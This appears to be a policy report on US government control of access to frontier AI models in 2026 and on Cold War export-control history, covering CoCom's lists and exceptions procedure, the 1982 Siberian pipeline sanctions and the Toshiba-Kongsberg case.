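In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was taking over such decisions more generally, and that Anthropic and OpenAI would need approval through a programme called Gold Eagle before bringing partners into a new launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government, since Anthropic had picked its own Glasswing partners and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House denied it, and an official said that "decisions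 on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" and that any engagement with the government was voluntary.

The public announcement of Gold Eagle does not resolve the disagreement. It describes a clearing house that collects reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates the response. Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that the announcement leaves open which AI developers would contribute models and which infrastructure operators would see the findings. Both accounts are probably partly true. The companies may have been legally free to refuse, but Anthropic had just lost its two best models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI had seen this happen, so a request from the same government would have put them under considerable pressure.

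The administration finished the framework for its voluntary review in early August and decided not to publish it. Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that American allies would have to guess how it worked. Under leaked terms reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers would limit their own employees' access to the model during the 30-day review, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

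By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the companies that had read it were the big ones and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. That month The Information described membership of the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but the criteria for admission were unclear to outsiders. American and foreign companies that fail to get in can wait for the general release. Foreign governments also do not know whether they can apply.

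As far as the public record shows, there was still no published list of countries for access to American frontier models in early December 2026. The lists of January 2025 and November 2026 did not cover the use of running models, Annex A to the June letter named organisations, not countries, and the G7 talks produced no list. Country tiers for hosted access are therefore only something that governments have discussed and analysts have predicted. The current arrangement consists of a general release open to most of the world, early access for partners whom the administration helps to choose, and an untested power to cut off foreigners again.

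### Was the cutoff justified?

The capability at issue was real. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, concede that a model of this class could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. But the published evidence favours Anthropic's position that Fable 5's safeguards had not failed in any way that mattered. When the company ran the tests from the disputed report on several weaker models, including a Chinese one, those models found the same vulnerabilities.

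That result matters only if the government should judge a model by what it adds to the tools already available. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts this "incremental-risk" test with one based on capability alone, under which a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models have it too. The incremental test keeps controls rare and spares American companies and their allies from restrictions that would deny little to an adversary. It also requires officials to know what every rival model can do, which is difficult. The capability test is easier to administer and lets a government act before it is certain, but it could apply to nearly every frontier model. Hoefer notes that CAISI already evaluates models before release, but no public standard links its findings to particular restrictions.

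Supporters of control can also point out that hosted access is the one form of AI a government can take back. But because officials can end access on any day, they can leave it in place while they check a report, which they could not do with published weights. The exception is harm that happens quickly and cannot be undone, such as an attack on a power grid or distillation by a rival. The risk of such harm makes a short emergency suspension defensible, but it does not explain why the government gave no written reasons, or why approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back while allied governments waited.

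The critics' best points are about procedure. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for graded access, including vetting experts and controlling the setting in which they use a model, but objects that nobody outside the US government can see the criteria or appeal against a decision. It contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Act sets out publicly when the AI Office may demand information about a model or evaluate it. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to help set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

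Critics have weaker evidence for their claims about what the cutoff has already done. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a response to the order. Z.ai released it the day after the order, which could have influenced the marketing and perhaps the timing, but not the decision to build the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. That rise began in late 2024, so the cutoff explains little of it. The loss of trust they describe is plausible, and RUSI also expects the cutoff to strengthen demands for sovereign AI, but eighteen days is too short for this to show in usage figures.

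Some of the administration's allies objected on commercial grounds. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best American models departed from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### Different versions for different countries

An alternative to cutting countries off is to give them a weaker model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will move towards this, keeping the most powerful systems for domestic use and giving allies delayed, monitored or limited versions. Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia would bargain for better models and shorter delays, while other countries would get more constrained versions that the United States could withdraw at shorter notice. The essay compares this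 with arms exports, in which the United States has sometimes kept its best equipment for itself. A fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it, but the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does.

Giving countries different levels of access is technically feasible, because Anthropic already does something like it with customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, and the company decides which customers get which. Extending this to countries would mean changing who qualifies for the less restricted version. It would also avoid part of the problem that caused the June shutdown, which was that Anthropic could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. The company does know when its customer is the Japanese government or a French electricity company, so a tier system is much easier to run for governments and large organisations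 than for individuals. The general public could keep using a single version everywhere.

For an ally, a weaker version of a model is clearly better than none, but it may be harder to plan around than a cap on chips. Poland could read its 2025 allowance in the regulations and count the chips as they arrived. Model capability has no comparable unit, and a developer could reduce what a hosted model will do in one field without the customer noticing at first. An ally would need either the right to test its version against the American one or a promise it could trust.

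The Chicago essay proposes an agreement to deal with some of this. Washington would tell allies what determines the level of capability they can access, when it may restrict that access and how they are protected against sudden withdrawal. It would revoke access only in emergencies. In return, allies with better access would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control their end users and limit onward transfer. These terms are sensible, and the allied obligations resemble the assurances that middle-group governments had to give under the January 2025 rule to get a larger chip cap. But the United States would give up some freedom of action over a technology it regards as vital, and the proposal does not specify what would happen if a president broke the promise. The administration has not adopted the proposal, and nothing it has published commits it to tiers by capability.

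## How CoCom agreed on a common list and kept it

From 1950 until 1994, CoCom's members kept a promise to withhold goods from the communist bloc without a treaty. An American promise to allies about access to AI would be a different kind of promise, but it would also have to outlast the president who made it.

The United States, Britain and France came up with the idea for CoCom in private talks after the Second World War. They then approached other European governments, several of which wanted to stay neutral or doubted that an embargo was legal, and finished the framework in November 1949. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, doubted that the agreement was ever written down. It thought the members had most likely made a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously.

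The three founders began work in January 1950 with Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey followed by the end of 1953. Spain and Australia later brought the total to seventeen. Ministers intended to meet occasionally to set policy, but they soon stopped meeting and left the work to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists in Paris.

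### The lists and the veto

CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about weapons. Most of their work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment.

The industrial list had three parts. Members agreed not to sell anything on List I to the communist bloc unless the others approved an exception. They could sell List II items up to a fixed quantity. They could sell List III items freely, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

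Members revised the lists every few years. For the 1979 review, each government had to submit its proposals at least four months in advance, and the others could answer with counterproposals. The delegates then considered a draft of what they had agreed on so far. After that, a government could propose a change to an item only if a second government supported it. American officials prepared by asking whether neutral or communist countries already made each item, how a military could use it, and whether an engineer could copy it by taking it apart.

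Under the unanimity rule, any member could veto adding an item to the list or removing one. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) supports the veto over additions, since governments will not enforce a control they never accepted. But its panel thought the veto over removals was a mistake, because one member could keep an item on the list after the control had lost the confidence of the others, who might then enforce it laxly. The panel suggested that some items drop off automatically unless members agreed to renew them.

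In practice the list did shrink, though mostly in the 1950s. According to estimates reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, it grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had fallen to 118 by July 1958, then rose again and settled at around 150. These counts are a crude measure, because one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of them.

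The United States also kept a longer list of its own. GAO (1979), Congress's auditor, counted 38 additional categories of industrial goods that American firms needed permission to export but their foreign competitors did not.

### A French computer for Chinese oil

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception. The delegates in Paris considered these requests once a week, and all of them had to agree to an exception. They looked at the item's technical capabilities, the buyer, the intended use and whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

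In *Computers for China*, Gong (2025) uses government archives to reconstruct one request. In February 1974, the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer company, and a French oil-survey firm offered China a large computer, later identified as the Cyber 172, for finding offshore oil. Control Data's Canadian subsidiary competed for the same order. After six months of talks, the French side won a $6.7 million contract.

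The French needed two American approvals: a US licence for Control Data, because the Cyber contained American technology, and the American delegate's vote in CoCom. The company applied for the licence in May 1975. American officials neither granted nor refused it, because they wanted a guarantee that the Chinese would not use the machine for weapons work. China would not accept inspections. In September the French government pressed Washington for a decision.

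The two sides then haggled over safeguards for a year. The State Department agreed to accept a letter about the computer's use in place of the formal statement it required from Soviet buyers. In March 1976 the Commerce Department set conditions that included restricting the computer to the seismic centre for at least three years. Control Data proposed instead to station a technician there for eighteen months, with the possibility of later visits. The Chinese importer accepted this in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access.

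On 20 October 1976 the Commerce Department approved the licence and the American delegate withdrew the objection in Paris. Control Data delivered the computer in September 1979, more than five years after the first offer.

CoCom's rules called for a decision 18 days after a government submitted a request. If necessary, the deadline was automatically extended by two weeks, and then by a week at a time if the applicant agreed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the United States broke these deadlines more than any other member. When auditors examined 76 requests from 1977, they found that some American export officials did not know the deadlines existed.

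### How many requests CoCom refused

The vast majority of requests succeeded. The Office of Technology Assessment gives these figures for the mid-1970s:

| Year | Requests | Of which American | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
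| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Over the four years CoCom refused 101 of 5,322 requests for exceptions, or about 2 per cent, and none of those refused was American. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed. It also submitted about two fifths of all requests, more than any other member, largely because it led the world in computers. Computers accounted for 63 per cent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977.

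The embargo could have been strict despite the low refusal rate, because governments screened requests before sending them to Paris, and companies had little reason to pursue sales they expected the Americans to block. Delay could also end a sale without a formal refusal. But the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, so the procedure had become a regular channel for trade.

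American success made the allies suspicious. French officials said that a country that lacked a product would block another member's sale of it until its own industry had caught up. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that the United States used the procedure to help its own companies and found none. It did find that some smaller governments relied on their industries for technical advice about requests, so a company could help assess a foreign competitor's sale.

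Member governments could also disagree over which of them should apply for an exception. In 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM computer for a Chinese factory. Japan objected that it should make the request, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine, mostly from parts made outside the United States. West Germany agreed with Japan. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted its own, and CoCom approved the sale.

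A government that lost the vote could still invoke its national interest and go ahead. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members did this only about twelve times in thirty years. More often, they kept awkward cases away from CoCom altogether. Britain, for example, first raised its proposed sale of Harrier jets to China directly with other governments. Some sales evaded the controls. Gong describes how the French used a Swiss subsidiary in 1972 to sell China an instrument for tracking missiles.

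### What held the members in

CoCom's members shared a fear of the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials in West Germany, France and Japan, and none of them questioned the need to withhold arms. They disagreed with Washington about restricting civilian goods that might have some indirect military use.

American aid mattered a great deal at the start. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for ending American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc.

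No country ever lost aid under the Act. The President could continue the aid if cutting it off would clearly harm American security, and he could avoid punishing an ally by citing a CoCom exception for the sale as a reason. The State Department also sent Congress an annual report listing the products, values and destinations of the sales the President had excused, and the prospect of this publicity may have discouraged some governments from allowing such sales.

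This leverage was shrinking by the mid-1950s. Aid fell to $2.0 billion in 1955, less than the $2.5 billion of trade with the East. *Consequences of a Relaxation of Non-Communist Controls on Trade* (1954), a US intelligence estimate published by the Office of the Historian, nevertheless predicted that Britain and the other members would almost certainly not risk a breach with Washington over trade controls, since they had far more at stake in the alliance than in any particular export.

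Access to American technology lasted longer as a source of pressure. French companies often built products with American components or know-how and needed American permission to re-export them. West Germany imported enriched uranium from the United States. When it planned to build a nuclear power station in the Soviet Union in the 1970s, it feared the United States might cut off the uranium to stop the deal. West Germany abandoned the project in 1976. The official reason was a disagreement with the Soviet Union over supplying electricity to West Berlin, but many observers suspected the reason was American objections in CoCom.

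Secrecy also helped by sparing governments from defending the embargo at home. German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because the French in particular would not acknowledge it publicly. Italy, where the Communist Party won nearly a third of the vote, was even more reluctant to admit its membership. Selwyn Lloyd, the British Foreign Secretary in the late 1950s, told Parliament that the details of the exceptions procedure were confidential (Hansard's *Exports to Soviet Bloc*).

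CoCom's secrecy hurt exporters, who could not see why it had approved one sale and refused another. The National Academies' panel thought members could publish anonymised decisions after about six months without revealing commercial secrets.

Some members found the embargo convenient. If Moscow or Beijing pressed Japan to sell ships or aircraft of obvious military value, the Japanese government could blame the CoCom list for its refusal. German companies watched for illegal sales by their foreign competitors, out of commercial self-interest. Most members gave up little by complying, because the bloc had few goods that Western buyers wanted and so could afford only limited imports, even without an embargo. Chinese customers matter far more to today's chip-equipment makers, so a similar agreement among those companies' governments would be harder to keep.

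### Bringing in the neutrals

Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom but made some of the goods on its lists. If they had sold these goods freely to the East, they could have undercut every member. Switzerland limited its strategic exports there under a quiet understanding with the United States, the Hotz–Linder agreement of 1951. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment described both countries' cooperation as informal and somewhat unpredictable. Although neither wanted to join CoCom, both wanted to avoid sales that would cause a serious confrontation.

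CoCom's effort became more organised in the 1980s, when one of its subcommittees reviewed about twenty non-members and sorted them by whether they shared CoCom's aims and how good their controls were, according to the National Academies. Australia, which had not yet joined, and New Zealand shared the aims. South Korea shared them but had inadequate controls. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland did not share the aims but applied some controls, while Singapore, Malaysia and India applied few or none. This was close to a tier list for friendly countries. US law also offered countries that adopted controls equivalent to CoCom's the same licensing terms as members, including automatic approval of some exports after 15 or 30 days.

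The United States asked neutral countries to stop CoCom goods from going on to the Soviet bloc, monitor the use of any they did allow through, control their own equivalent products, and help with enforcement. By 1987 no agreement had come close to meeting all four requests. The European neutrals agreed to control selected goods from CoCom countries, but mostly refused to control what they made themselves.

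That split makes sense because a Swedish company that needed American components had a strong reason to protect its supply, whereas CoCom had no such leverage over a product that Sweden designed and built alone. The National Academies' panel concluded that pressure without incentives was unlikely to work on many neutral governments. It recommended shorter lists, better licensing terms and an offer to relax American re-export controls.

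### The bargain of 1954

After the Korean War, Britain wanted a much shorter list. Peter Thorneycroft, the British trade minister, told Parliament in July 1954 that the aim was to deny the bloc goods that would "significantly strengthen their power of aggression" and to expand other trade (Hansard, 1954). The government had at first demanded an abrupt and drastic cut. According to minutes published by the Office of the Historian, Harold Stassen, who ran American foreign aid, persuaded the British in London talks to accept a rapid but orderly review of every item, with help from Winston Churchill and Anthony Eden.

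Thorneycroft announced the result on 26 July. The embargo list would fall from about 250 items to 170, and the list of goods subject to quantity limits from 90 to 20, as Hansard records. Members would only monitor exports of a further 60 items, and they could not yet agree on ships.

In the same agreement, members promised to enforce the shorter list better. Members that had let goods pass freely through their ports would introduce transit controls. Britain would also regulate deals in which its traders arranged sales to the bloc from other countries. During the talks, it had offered to introduce such controls alongside the short list if Washington felt strongly about them (Office of the Historian).

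The cut was a defeat for Americans who wanted to restrain the whole Soviet economy, but a reasonable compromise for those mainly concerned with military technology. American intelligence agencies had predicted in March that members would find a short list easier to enforce and would argue less over individual items. The agencies had also predicted, correctly, that pressure for further relaxation would continue after the cut.

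### Britain abandons the China list

During the Korean War the allies set up a separate China Committee and imposed tighter restrictions on China than on the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. CoCom chose items for the Soviet list by fairly strict military criteria, while the China list covered most major types of industrial goods.

The 1954 agreement widened the gap because it shortened the list only for the Soviet bloc. For China, members kept the older, longer list and a special China list, as a CIA document shows. British exporters could now sell many goods to the Soviet Union that they could not sell to China, even though the Soviet Union could send them on to its ally. One Conservative MP told Thorneycroft that it was "quite meaningless" to deny China what the Soviet Union could buy.

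Members first got around the rules through exceptions. Kalijarvi (1957) reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that exceptions for embargoed goods to China rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. He wrote that the United States had until then held off every attempt to revise the China list itself.

Britain had nearly broken away earlier, in December 1955, when it decided to reduce its China controls on its own. The US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked Harold Macmillan, then Foreign Secretary, to wait until they could discuss it. Macmillan agreed but said it would be very difficult (Dulles, 1955, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). In the spring of 1957 Washington finally offered a compromise that would free some goods for peaceful use and keep others under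 embargo. The China Committee met in Paris in May and failed to agree.

On 30 May 1957 Selwyn Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). Most members followed, as he had expected, and the differential ended within the year, although the United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

The United States did not retaliate. President Eisenhower said at a press conference on 5 June that he did not see much advantage in keeping the differential, but he did not call for removing it completely. Macmillan, by then Prime Minister, thanked him for keeping things quiet and was pleased that the dispute had caused little trouble in Congress or the press (Macmillan, in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*).

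Britain's departure damaged the China list so much partly because the other members tended to follow its lead. American intelligence agencies had noted in 1954 that none of them had ever been willing to go further than the British. But Britain abandoned only the stricter rules for China. The wider agreement survived because Britain stayed in CoCom and kept the embargo on everything the Soviet list covered.

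Members revived the differential in a milder form in the late 1960s. Gong writes that they simplified licensing for the Soviet Union on 42 items but not for China, to hinder its nuclear programme. By March 1975 they treated the two countries differently only on computers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States proposed to treat China better than the Soviet Union. German officials had warned that any such preference might break CoCom up, but several members quickly supported the proposal, and CoCom reached a consensus in spring 1980.

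Two differences between the episodes help explain their outcomes. In 1957 China and the Soviet Union were allies, so goods could reach China, the more restricted country, through the Soviet Union. By 1980 the two were enemies. The 1950s rules also reduced members' sales, while the 1980 preference let them sell more.

### Coercion or bargaining

Scholars disagree about why the allies cooperated. One view is that the United States forced them to. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was true of the early years, when "enormous economic leverage" created CoCom and held it together. The timing partly fits, since the list was longest when American aid was large and shrank as aid declined. But the Korean War ended in the same period, which gave governments another reason to relax the controls.

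The main problem with the coercion theory is that CoCom lasted almost four decades after most of the aid had gone. Officials in Europe and Japan still considered it useful in 1979. Coercion also worked unevenly. In 1962 the United States wanted its allies to stop selling the Soviet Union large steel pipes for an oil pipeline. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would block the plan in CoCom. West Germany, which depended heavily on American protection, forced its companies to cancel signed contracts. Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling.

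The other view is that members mostly believed in the bargain they struck. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) distinguishes a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary goods of direct military value, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken its whole economy. The allies were much more willing to support a strategic embargo. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which studies economic sanctions more generally, emphasizes whether the leading country makes a credible commitment, for instance by accepting costs itself and working through an international institution.

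The records of 1954 and 1957 support the bargaining view fairly well. Members accepted better enforcement when the list became shorter, and abandoned the China rules when they could no longer see a military purpose in them. The National Academies' panel found the same pattern in the 1980s. Members tightened their controls on machine tools, robotics and chipmaking equipment even while quarrelling with Washington over a Siberian gas pipeline. But they resisted when the United States tried to add oil and gas equipment to CoCom's list to punish Soviet conduct in Poland.

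Martin's point about costs is harder to apply. The United States kept a stricter list than its allies, so its own companies lost sales and the allies did not bear the whole burden. But it also won the most exceptions, and the allies gave it little credit for restraint. The best explanation probably combines the two views. The United States used pressure to start the coalition and sometimes to extend the list beyond what the allies wanted, but it could not keep the extra items there for long without their agreement.

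### Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union?

The most detailed estimate covers only the early 1950s. In March 1954, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet bloc would import an extra $500 million to $1 billion of goods a year if the West dropped most controls but kept the embargo on arms, nuclear materials and a short list of advanced goods. Trade between the European Soviet bloc and the rest of the world had fallen by about 25 per cent since 1948, partly because of the controls and partly because Moscow wanted to be self-sufficient.

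They then compared what the bloc was paying to make or smuggle these goods with what it would pay in an open market. The difference was $300 million to $600 million a year, or 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of the European bloc's national product. The effect was small because the bloc had already moved scarce materials out of less important industries, found substitutes and built new factories. The controls had hurt most just after the West imposed them.

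The intelligence chiefs of the army, the navy and the Joint Staff partly disagreed. They accepted that the gain would be small in quantity but thought it could make "significantly important additions" to military strength. Their objection has some force, because a national average can hide a shortage of one component that delays a weapons programme, and the agencies themselves believed that relaxing the controls would relieve various bottlenecks.

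At a meeting of the National Security Council, an official named Williams argued that the controls had worked. He said the Soviet Union had paid five times the original price for some items through clandestine trade and was still short of copper and hydraulic presses (ICAAD, an advocacy group that hosts the minutes). High black-market prices show that a control raised the price of the goods, but also that the buyer was still getting at least some of them. Such arguments did not persuade Eisenhower, who told the Council that his views on the "futility of much of our trade controls" needed no repeating (ICAAD).

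The pipe embargo delayed the Soviet pipeline by about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production, which was not the result its supporters wanted.

The evidence for later decades is mostly expert judgement. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked European and Japanese officials and businesspeople whether things would be different without CoCom, the general answer was "yes, but not much". They expected governments to keep their own bans on military technology and thought the difficulty of doing business with the Soviet Union would limit other sales. But these respondents had an interest in looser controls. The National Academies' panel was more positive in 1987, after CoCom members had updated the list and tightened enforcement. It judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" and considered multilateral controls essential to denying or significantly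 delaying Soviet access to strategic technology. The panel did not estimate how many years the controls had delayed that access.

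## How controls were enforced against allies and their firms

CoCom had no inspectors and could not punish anyone. Each member licensed and prosecuted its own companies. If American officials thought an ally was too lax, they had to persuade its government or act against its companies directly.

American extraterritorial controls could apply to many allied companies because they had American parents, built to American designs under licence, or bought American parts. A company that broke the rules risked losing access to American goods and know-how. But its own government could order it to make a sale the United States had forbidden, as happened to several European firms in the summer of 1982.

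### The Siberian gas pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry gas from the Urengoy field in Siberia to Western Europe, and European companies were going to supply much of the equipment. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) cites estimates that Western Europe's imports of Soviet gas would roughly double, from 25.5 billion cubic metres in 1980 to nearly 54 billion by 1988. That would be about 30 per cent of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, but only 5 or 6 per cent of all the energy used in Western Europe.

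European governments wanted Soviet gas to reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and they wanted the factory orders. AEG-Kanis, a West German company, had a contract worth $265 million, and its parent might have gone bankrupt without it, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The Reagan administration feared that the gas would give Moscow leverage over Europe in a crisis, and it saw no reason to help the struggling Soviet economy.

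On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the Solidarity trade union. Sixteen days later the United States suspended licences for selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, after giving its allies about five hours' warning. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting patented rotors for the compressors that European companies had promised to deliver, according to another Congressional Research Service brief (1982).

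At first the ban did not cover goods that Europeans made themselves. The State Department wanted to keep it that way while it was asking the allies for similar measures, according to a February agenda paper, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982). It also used the possibility of a wider ban as leverage. In March the European Community cut imports of about sixty Soviet products by roughly $150 million in total. By May the OECD, a group of mostly Western economies, had raised the interest rate on Soviet credit.

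Reagan wanted tighter limits on credit. He thought he had obtained a promise at a summit in Versailles in early June, but the French and West German leaders soon made clear that they had conceded very little. On 18 June he extended the ban to European companies.

Under the new rules, an American-owned or American-controlled company needed Washington's permission to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if it was incorporated in France and used only French technology. An independent European company needed permission if its product derived from American technical data on which it paid royalties, however long ago it had received the data. The compressor makers were all General Electric licensees, but only the French company Alsthom could make the rotors itself. The rules therefore stopped Alsthom from supplying its French-made rotors to British or German companies.

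The European Community (1982) sent Washington a legal protest in August, arguing that a state may regulate people and goods on its territory, and its own nationals elsewhere, but that goods and technology have no nationality. American law already forbade US companies to take part in certain foreign boycotts, so Washington was imposing on Europeans what it would not tolerate at home. The Community also noted that the administration had used its foreign policy powers rather than its national security powers. This was the most damaging point, because it meant Washington had not formally claimed any military danger.

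The United States had some legal arguments for its position. Cogswell points out in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* that the Export Administration Act let the President control exports for foreign policy reasons. Some European companies had also signed contracts agreeing to follow American export rules, although the Community replied that a private contract cannot give a foreign government jurisdiction. *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2016) reports that even some of the administration's own lawyers thought the legal basis was insufficient, but treats this as a minority view.

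The political case was better than the legal one. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) praised the administration for drawing attention to the weakness of the Soviet economy and the danger of relying on Soviet energy. Russia's cuts in gas supplies to Europe in 2022 suggest that the worry about energy was sound. But European governments thought their energy policy was theirs to decide.

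On 2 August the government of Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe, forbade four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, to comply with the American order. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which Parliament had passed after disputes over American antitrust cases. West Germany told its companies to honour their contracts but did not issue a similar order.

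The French government ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver the compressors it had built. The American parent unsuccessfully asked a federal court to protect it from US penalties. In late August the freighter *Borodine* left Le Havre for Riga with three compressors. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.*, the United States responded by banning exports of American goods and technology to Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a main contractor. It later penalised companies in Britain, Italy and West Germany as well. In September a Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union, and rejected the American ban as an excuse.

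Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other sources of energy, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to monitor credit. France said the same day that it was not a party to any such agreement. The agreement mainly let Reagan retreat without admitting it, but the studies had some effect. In 1983 the members of the International Energy Agency agreed to avoid undue dependence on any one gas supplier.

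The pipeline went ahead, and Siberian gas reached France in early 1984. American exporters bore part of the cost of the sanctions. Caterpillar, for example, lost sales of pipe-laying machines to its Japanese rival Komatsu. The allies also resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, under an agreement that Reagan extended during the dispute. Lisa Martin's argument that a leading country must accept costs itself fits this episode better than it fits CoCom's routine work. Nephew, who draws much of his history from her book, also stresses the need to show readiness to absorb costs.

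CoCom survived the quarrel. Its members' next big enforcement dispute was over machine tools that two companies had already sold.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

A submarine's propeller makes noise partly because bubbles form and collapse around its blades. Smoother, more precisely shaped blades make fewer bubbles, so the submarine is harder to hear. Cutting such blades requires a very large milling machine that can move its tool along several axes at once. CoCom members had agreed not to sell these machines to the Soviet bloc.

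In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls through its trading company. Toshiba Machine's licence application described the machines as a simpler model that it could legally export, and the Japanese trade ministry approved the sale without inspecting them. Kongsberg's trading company also misled the Norwegian authorities. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four smaller ones.

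The governments learned of the fraud from Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the sale and wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its blanket denial. American officials raised the matter again in 1986 with little more success. The Japanese authorities took serious action only in 1987, after Norwegian investigators found evidence at Kongsberg and the story reached the American press.

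Japan then banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined it two million yen, or about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The penalties were light partly because the time limit for prosecuting the main sale had passed. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned, although investigators had not shown that the parent knew about the sale. Norway's government closed Kongsberg's trading company and tightened the export law.

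Members of the US Congress wanted much harsher punishment. Several smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban products from both the Toshiba and Kongsberg groups. American manufacturers that relied on Toshiba components lobbied against a broad ban, and the Reagan administration also favored a milder penalty. The trade law of 1988 barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It barred their parent companies only from US government contracts, with exceptions.

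These penalties also applied to foreign companies for their conduct abroad, but neither government ordered its companies to defy Washington, whereas Britain and France had done so in 1982. Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and its maximum export ban from one year to three. In January 1988 senior officials from the CoCom countries agreed to enforce the controls more strictly and to shorten the list of controlled goods, much as they had in 1954.

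How much the machines helped the Soviet Navy is still uncertain. Pentagon officials said the machines had allowed it to build much quieter submarines, and estimates quoted in Congress put the cost of restoring the American lead at tens of billions of dollars. But Soviet submarines had started getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Engineers can also make a submarine quieter without a special milling machine, by mounting its machinery on shock-absorbing supports. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, had given the Soviet Navy good reason to believe the Americans could easily hear its submarines. Norwegian police also found that French, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools with Kongsberg controls before Toshiba Machine did.

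The machines probably helped the Soviet Union make good propellers faster and more consistently. The public evidence does not separate their effect from other causes, so the largest estimates of the damage were little more than guesses.

This uncertainty did little to help the companies, because they had lied to their own governments about machines with an obvious military use. By contrast, the pipeline contracts were lawful in Europe, and European governments supported them.

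### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools

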